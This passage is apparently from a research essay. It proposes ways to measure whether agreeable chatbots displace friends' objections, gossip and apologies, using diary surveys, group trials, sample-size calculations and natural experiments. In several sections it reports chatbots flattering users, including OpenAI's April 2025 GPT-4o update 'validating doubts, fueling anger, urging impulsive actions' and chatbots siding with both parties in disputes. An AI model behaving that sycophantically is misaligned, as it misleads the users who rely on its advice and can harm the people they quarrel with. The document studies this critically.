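A confidant's objection is likely to disappear first, since other people can keep shunning the user or gossiping maliciously about them whatever the chatbot says. If so, people would lose mild corrections from friends before they escaped the harshest punishments. That would be a loss for Daniel and Sam, and would do little for Priya. It could still be a gain for the teenager, because the objection he avoids would have harmed him.

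## What evidence could detect a change

To find out whether chatbots remove friends' mild objections, harsher sanctions, both or neither, researchers would have to follow particular offences and record who heard about each one, what those people did and whether the offender made amends. Most studies of chatbots have instead asked users how they felt or what they intended to do.

### Outcomes that would count for or against the argument

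| Measure | Result that would support the argument | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Share of breaches after which people confront, gossip about or avoid the offender | One or more falls and nothing rises to replace it | No change, or confrontation rises as gossip falls |
| Share of breaches after which the offender apologises or makes amends | Falls | Stays the same or rises |
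| Number of acquaintances who have heard about a breach two weeks later | Falls, especially among people about to deal with the offender | Stays the same |
| Agreement among acquaintances about the offender | Falls | Stays the same or rises |
| How appropriate people think each sanction is | Approval of rebukes and gossip falls, and approval of doing nothing rises, for the same breaches | Stays the same |

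A fall in gossip alone would be weak evidence, since people who rehearse with a chatbot may settle more quarrels directly and so gossip less. The clearest support for the argument would be a fall in both gossip and apologies with no rise in confrontation.

Shares can also mislead if people change their minds about what counts as a breach. Suppose Maya tells a friend about four of the ten things that annoy her in a month. If a chatbot persuades her that two more things were wrong, and she tells only the chatbot about them, the share she tells her friend about falls from 40% to 33%, although her friend hears as many complaints as before. Researchers should therefore report the number of complaints as well as the share, and have outsiders rate how serious each breach was.

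The Dutch diary study by Molho and colleagues asked participants about wrongs that other people had committed, but not about wrongs they were accused of themselves. A new version could also ask participants whether anyone had objected to something they did, and whether they had apologised.

Dores Cruz and colleagues have already written questions about how widely gossip spreads. They asked people who had heard gossip how many times they had heard the same information before and how many other sources had shared it. They also had each participant list the initials of the 15 people they dealt with most. Researchers could combine these methods by asking how many of the 15 people on Maya's list have heard about the pans, and whether any of them is looking for a flatmate.

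Agreement is harder to measure because it requires several people's opinions of the same person. Suppose four friends each say whether they think well of Tom and of a neighbour, Ana. If one thinks well of Tom and three think well of Ana, half of the eight opinions are good, so h is 0.5. h_G is the share of the other three friends who hold the same good opinion, averaged over all the good opinions. None of the others agree with Tom's one supporter, and two agree with each of Ana's three supporters, which makes 6 matches out of a possible 12. So h_G is also 0.5, and the friends agree no more than chance would produce. If nobody thinks well of Tom and all four think well of Ana, h is still 0.5 but h_G is 1. A real study would need many more people. Some disagreement would also be harmless, since Tom may treat one friend better than another.

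For the last measure, researchers could repeat the 57-country survey by Eriksson and colleagues with the same scenarios. Such ratings probably change slowly, so a stable result after two or three years would be only weak evidence against the argument.

### Diary surveys repeated over the years

The cheapest design would be to repeat the Dutch diary study every year with new participants and a few extra questions. After each breach, participants would say whether they had told a chatbot, whether they had told a person, and which came first. Researchers should ask again a week or two later, as Molho and colleagues did, in case people tell someone later. These follow-ups need care, since only 72% of participants in the Dutch study answered the first and 40% the second, partly because a technical fault kept 55 people from receiving the second.

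Repeating the 2018 Dutch survey with the same wording could show whether people now gossip less often than they did then. It could not show that chatbots caused any decline, because the pandemic and the spread of home working since 2018 could also have changed how much people gossip.

Comparing breaches within one year has a different problem, because people may take their worst grievances to both chatbots and friends. The diary would then show more gossip after chatbot conversations even if each conversation slightly reduced it. Comparing each person's breaches with others of similar seriousness would help, but two breaches with the same rating can still differ in how much they upset someone.

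Frequent surveys can at least establish the order of events. Zhang and colleagues surveyed users of companion chatbots only twice, so they estimated chatbot use between the surveys by averaging the two measurements and adding random variation. Because this estimate partly depends on use at the second survey, it cannot show whether chatbot use came before the change in well-being. Monthly surveys would measure use during that period instead of estimating it.

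### Trials that include the other people in the quarrel

Only random assignment can separate the effect of using a chatbot from the reasons people turn to one. Ibrahim and colleagues' three-week trial relied on users' self-reports. A trial of norm enforcement would need to recruit whole flats, teams or groups of friends, so that if one member reports apologising to another, researchers could ask the other person whether they noticed.

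The trial should include at least three groups, given an approving chatbot, a neutral one or no chatbot. A difference between the first two groups would show the effect of approval, while a difference between the neutral chatbot and none would show the effect of having something to talk to. Researchers should survey all the groups equally often, since being asked regularly about quarrels may itself prompt people to deal with them.

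Researchers could also test whether small effects add up by varying how many members of each group receive an approving chatbot. Suppose a group of four raises one fewer objection a month when one member has the chatbot. If the drop is larger than four when all of them have it, members are making one another less likely to object. If the drop is smaller than four, members are probably making up for some of one another's missing objections.

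Asking friends whether they have heard about Tom's pans would reveal the story to those who hadn't. Researchers could instead ask each friend to describe anything they have recently heard about each member of the group, and match the answers to Maya's account. Everyone, including Tom, would have to agree to take part. Groups willing to do this may get on unusually well, and people who know that their friends are answering questions about them may behave better than usual.

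Zhao and colleagues paid ChatGPT users to give up AI for two weeks. They asked a control group to abstain for a single day, so that both groups would feel they were taking part in the same kind of study. Even so, 86% of the two-week group completed the trial's final survey, compared with 74% of the one-day group, perhaps because the two-week group could earn a bonus of $80 and the one-day group only $5.71. The researchers adjusted for the people who left, but this works only if the information they collected explains who dropped out. Of the two-week participants who finished, 81% had complied fully, so the results may understate the effect of a complete break.

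The choice of outcome matters as much as the design. *Tailored to you* (2026) uses one that researchers could easily reuse. In its week-long trial, participants rated how comfortable they would be asking a chatbot, an acquaintance, a friend or an expert for advice. Afterwards they were most comfortable asking the chatbot, rating it 0.62 standard deviations above a friend and 1.26 above an acquaintance. These ratings could give early warning that chatbots are replacing people as sources of advice, but someone may feel more comfortable asking a chatbot and still ring their sister.

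The chatbot in a trial should also resemble the one people use at home. In the both-sides test by Klem and Peters, Gemini 3 Flash cleared both parties in 11.1% of pairs when used through its API, but in 20.3% to 21.5% of pairs in the consumer version, depending on the run.

### How many people a trial would need

Suppose researchers want to detect a fall in the share of breaches that people tell someone else about, from the 44.1% that Molho and colleagues found to 40%. They want an 80% chance of detecting a fall of this size if it is real, and a 5% risk of reporting a difference when there is none. If all reports were independent, the number of breaches needed in each arm of the trial would be

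n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two shares, 1.96 corresponds to the 5% risk, and 0.84 corresponds to the 80% chance. The calculation is 7.84 × (0.2465 + 0.2400) / 0.001681, or about 2,270 breaches per arm.

The reports would not be independent, however, because someone who gossips about one breach is more likely to gossip about the next. Five reports from Maya are therefore less informative than one report each from five people. The usual correction multiplies the required sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of reports per person and ρ (rho) is the correlation between reports from the same person. Participants in the Dutch diary reported breaches on about five days each over two weeks. If we assume ρ is 0.2, the multiplier is 1 + 4 × 0.2 = 1.8, and each arm needs about 4,090 breaches, or roughly 820 people.

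| Reports per person | Assumed correlation | Breaches needed per arm | People needed per arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 2,270 | 454 |
| 5 | 0.1 | 3,180 | 636 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 4,090 | 817 |
| 5 | 0.4 | 5,900 | 1,180 |
| 10 | 0.2 | 6,360 | 636 |

Doubling the length of the diary reduces the number of participants needed by less than a quarter, because each further report from the same person adds less information. If a fifth of participants drop out, as in the trial by Zhao and colleagues, researchers would have to recruit about 1,020 people per arm to end up with 817. Molho and colleagues had 257 participants in total. A study of that size, split into two arms, could reliably detect a fall only if it were about ten percentage points or more.

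Assigning whole groups requires still more people, because flatmates' reports also resemble one another. If each group has four members who together report 20 breaches, with an average correlation of 0.1 between reports, the multiplier is 2.9. Each arm would need about 330 groups, or 1,320 people.

The real fall may also be smaller than four points. If participants take one breach in five to a chatbot, and the chatbot affects only those, the share of those breaches they tell someone else about would have to drop from 44.1% to 23.6% to lower the overall share to 40%. Detecting a fall half as large would require about four times as many participants, or 3,300 per arm with the original assumptions. A trial with 820 people per arm that found no difference would be some evidence against a four-point fall, but not against a one-point fall.

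### Games in which players can ask for advice

Researchers can isolate a single step of the argument much more easily in laboratory games. In the public goods game that Wu and colleagues used, for example, players could have a short private conversation after seeing what the others contributed and before writing a note or paying to fine someone. Some players would talk to an approving chatbot, some to a neutral one, and some to nobody.

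If both chatbots reduced the number of notes players sent, having somewhere to complain would be enough to displace gossip. If only the approving chatbot did, its approval would be responsible. Researchers would also have to check whether contributions fell, because players might have been sending more notes than cooperation required. They could have low contributors talk to a chatbot too, after being criticized, to test whether approval makes them less likely to raise their contributions in the next round.

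These games usually give everyone an accurate record of what each player did, which leaves little room for one-sided stories. To allow for such stories, experimenters could have the computer occasionally reduce a player's contribution without telling the others why. A player who seemed to have held back could then blame the computer, truthfully or not, much as Tom might blame his long shifts.

The sample would again have to be large. Wu and colleagues had 265 players, and the increase in contributions they found with gossip narrowly missed statistical significance. Detecting an effect half that size with 80% power would take about seven times as many players, or close to 1,900 to compare two conditions.

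Two recent experiments come close to this design. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants were asked how much of a £97 lottery prize they would give to a malaria charity if they won. Some discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant, and some with nobody. The chatbot affirmed participants' plans in 87% of conversations, and human advisers did so in 47%. Donations averaged £25.80 after talking to the chatbot, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 with no advice, but these differences could easily be due to chance.

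This is some evidence, though not strong evidence, that an agreeable adviser doesn't necessarily change what people do. Donations in the chatbot group were 15% lower than in the group without advice, and the experiment was too small to rule out a real difference of that size. Deciding how much to give to charity also differs from deciding whether to apologise, because nobody has accused the donor of anything.

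Maier and colleagues' results also support using live conversations, because a chatbot's answer to a standard question may reveal little about what it will advise a particular user. When they put the decision to ChatGPT directly, it gave the whole £97 to charity in all 20 attempts, but the amounts it suggested to participants averaged only £36.70, almost the same as human advisers suggested. Only 64% of participants with a human adviser believed they were talking to a person, so researchers who want a comparison with friends should use real friends.

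In the other experiment, reported in *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (Leib, Köbis and Soraperra, 2025), evaluators could pay to punish people who had acted selfishly. They were more lenient if the person had been advised to be selfish and harsher if the person had ignored advice to be generous. Whether the advice came from an AI or a human made no difference to the punishment. If the same holds among friends, Tom could escape some blame by showing them that a chatbot had told him he was in the right. But the evaluators had no adviser, so the experiment does not show whether a chatbot would have changed their willingness to punish.

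### Outages, new models and the April 2025 update

Sometimes a company or a government changes millions of people's access to chatbots at once, for reasons unrelated to their disputes. Researchers can then compare the people affected with similar people who were not, a method economists call difference-in-differences. Suppose one country blocks a chatbot, and the share of norm breaches that people tell someone about rises from 44% to 47% there and from 44% to 45% in a neighbouring country. The estimated effect of the block is two percentage points, provided that the share would have changed by the same amount in both countries without it.

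Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025) studied how Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT affected the work of open-source software developers. The ban was in 2023, when few people were likely to be consulting ChatGPT about their flatmates, so it would probably reveal little about gossip. Other researchers have studied outages. Singapore Management University reports that stock trading fell roughly 10% below its average level during ChatGPT outages. A working paper, *AI Downtime as Digital Disruption*, examines Reddit discussions of the December 2024 outage and describes emotional as well as practical reliance on the chatbot. People who post about an outage probably miss the chatbot more than most users do.

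A chatbot outage could show whether people who cannot reach a chatbot contact someone else. With participants' consent, researchers could count their calls and messages to friends before, during and after the outage. But a short outage may only delay a conversation. An outage also removes every kind of reply, so researchers could not separate the effect of the chatbot's approval from the effect of having a chatbot at all.

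In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT more agreeable without changing its availability. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version of GPT-4o flattered users and was also "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions". OpenAI began releasing it on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Late on Sunday it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the problem, and on Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

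The update resembles an experiment because users did not choose it and OpenAI did not announce it in advance. No published study appears to have used it to measure gossip, apologies or anything else that users did to one another. The main obstacle is that the update was at full strength for only about two and a half days, and at the rate in the Dutch diary study, a person notices about one breach in that time.

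Suppose people described 5% of breaches to ChatGPT, and the update made them ten percentage points less likely to tell another person about those breaches. The share of all breaches they told another person about would fall by half a percentage point. Detecting that drop would have required about 154,000 breaches in each group, and so roughly as many people answering surveys that weekend. Quarrels also take longer than a weekend to resolve, so many of the apologies the update might have prevented would not yet have been due.

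Finding a comparison group is also difficult. Users of other chatbots are one possibility, but they may differ from ChatGPT users. Paying users are another, because OpenAI restored the old version for free users first, according to a post by its chief executive, Sam Altman, in Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong*. But he hoped to finish with paying users the same day, and a gap of a few hours is too short to be useful.

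OpenAI had a much better comparison before the release, when it ran an A/B test comparing a small number of users who had the update with users who didn't. It looked at ratings, preferences and patterns of use, and found that people liked the new version. If it had also asked both groups a week later whether they had told anyone else about a quarrel or apologised for one, it would have had direct evidence of whether the update affected informal norm enforcement.

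In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as ChatGPT's default model. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) reports that many users complained that the new model did not behave socially like the old one, and that OpenAI soon brought GPT-4o back for paying users. Free users lost it for longer, so researchers can compare the two groups over weeks. But paying users could choose their model, and those most attached to GPT-4o had the most reason to go back to it. Researchers should therefore compare everyone who had the option with everyone who did not, whichever model they used.

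Researchers would also have to check how much the replies had changed. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports that users described GPT-4o's successors as "cold" and "robotic", but a colder chatbot may side with its users just as often. Giving GPT-4o and its successors the same disputes would show whether it does, as long as researchers saved GPT-4o's replies before it became unavailable.

### Why chat logs and national trends cannot settle the question

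Chat logs are the largest source of data on what people tell chatbots. They can show how often a user complains about someone and whether the chatbot sides with the user, but not whom the user would have told instead. Anthropic acknowledges this limitation of its own study of Claude conversations, and adds that transcripts do not show whether Claude changed anyone's mind. It suggests interviewing people after they receive guidance.

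Logs also contain only the quarrels that people bring to a chatbot. They show what Tom did next only if Maya comes back to report it. The people who come back may be those whose quarrels are continuing, so the logs would seldom include apologies that worked.

Combining chat logs with surveys could help detect a change. Researchers from OpenAI and MIT analysed millions of ChatGPT conversations and surveyed 4,000 users, according to MIT Media Lab's *OpenAI says ChatGPT might be making its most frequent users more lonely*. In a separate trial, 981 people were asked to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. Platformer's *How chatbots could spark the next big mental health crisis* reports that heavy users in both studies were lonelier and socialised less. But trial participants chose how far to exceed the five minutes, so people who were already lonely may have talked to ChatGPT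 more.

National statistics on trust or loneliness are even less useful, because both also depend on work, housing, health and politics. If a quarter of adults used AI as heavily as the people in the trial by Zhao and colleagues, and this raised their loneliness by the 0.10 standard deviations measured there, the national average would rise by only 0.025 standard deviations. A recession or a change in the survey's wording could easily hide an effect that small.

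These statistics also measure the wrong thing, because Maya can feel less lonely while her friends hear nothing about Tom. Trust might even rise at first if enforcement weakened, because people would hear fewer stories about others behaving badly. Neither a rise nor a fall in national trust would therefore show whether chatbots had weakened informal enforcement.

### What companies could release

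Companies could answer several of these questions without publishing anyone's conversations. With a shared definition of a dispute, every company could report the following figures each month for each version of its chatbot:

- the share of conversations in which a user describes a dispute with someone they know
- how often the user appears to be the offender, the wronged party or partly both
- how often the chatbot sides with the user, objects, or asks for the other person's view
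- how often it suggests talking to the other person or to a friend.

Software can sort conversations into these categories without an employee reading them, as Anthropic's already does for personal guidance. A company could then withhold figures based on only a few users and add a little random noise to the rest, so that nobody could tell whether a particular person was included. Exact release dates for each version in each country would also help, and they contain no personal information.

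Sharing chats raises a privacy problem even when the user consents. Maya can agree to share hers, but they are full of details about Tom, who hasn't agreed. Researchers who need more than totals could send their analysis to the company to run and receive only the results, so that no transcript leaves its servers.

The most valuable data would come from the A/B tests that companies already run. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) shows what they could publish. It compares the behaviour of people using two versions of a chatbot, based on one session from each of more than 8,000 consenting users. A company could make the same comparison for conversations about disputes. A week later, it could ask a random sample of consenting users in each group whether they had told anyone else about the dispute, whether they had spoken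 to the other person, and whether either of them had apologised.

Such a test would reach far more people than an academic trial could afford to, and it would show whether a more agreeable version changes what users do. It would still depend on users' self-reports, and everyone in it would have a chatbot, so it could not show what they would do without one. Users could also donate their data to independent researchers. In the follow-up to the trial by Zhao and colleagues, 326 of 442 participants shared records of how much they used ChatGPT. Those records contain no conversations, but researchers could match them with diaries kept by the same users and any flatmates who agreed.
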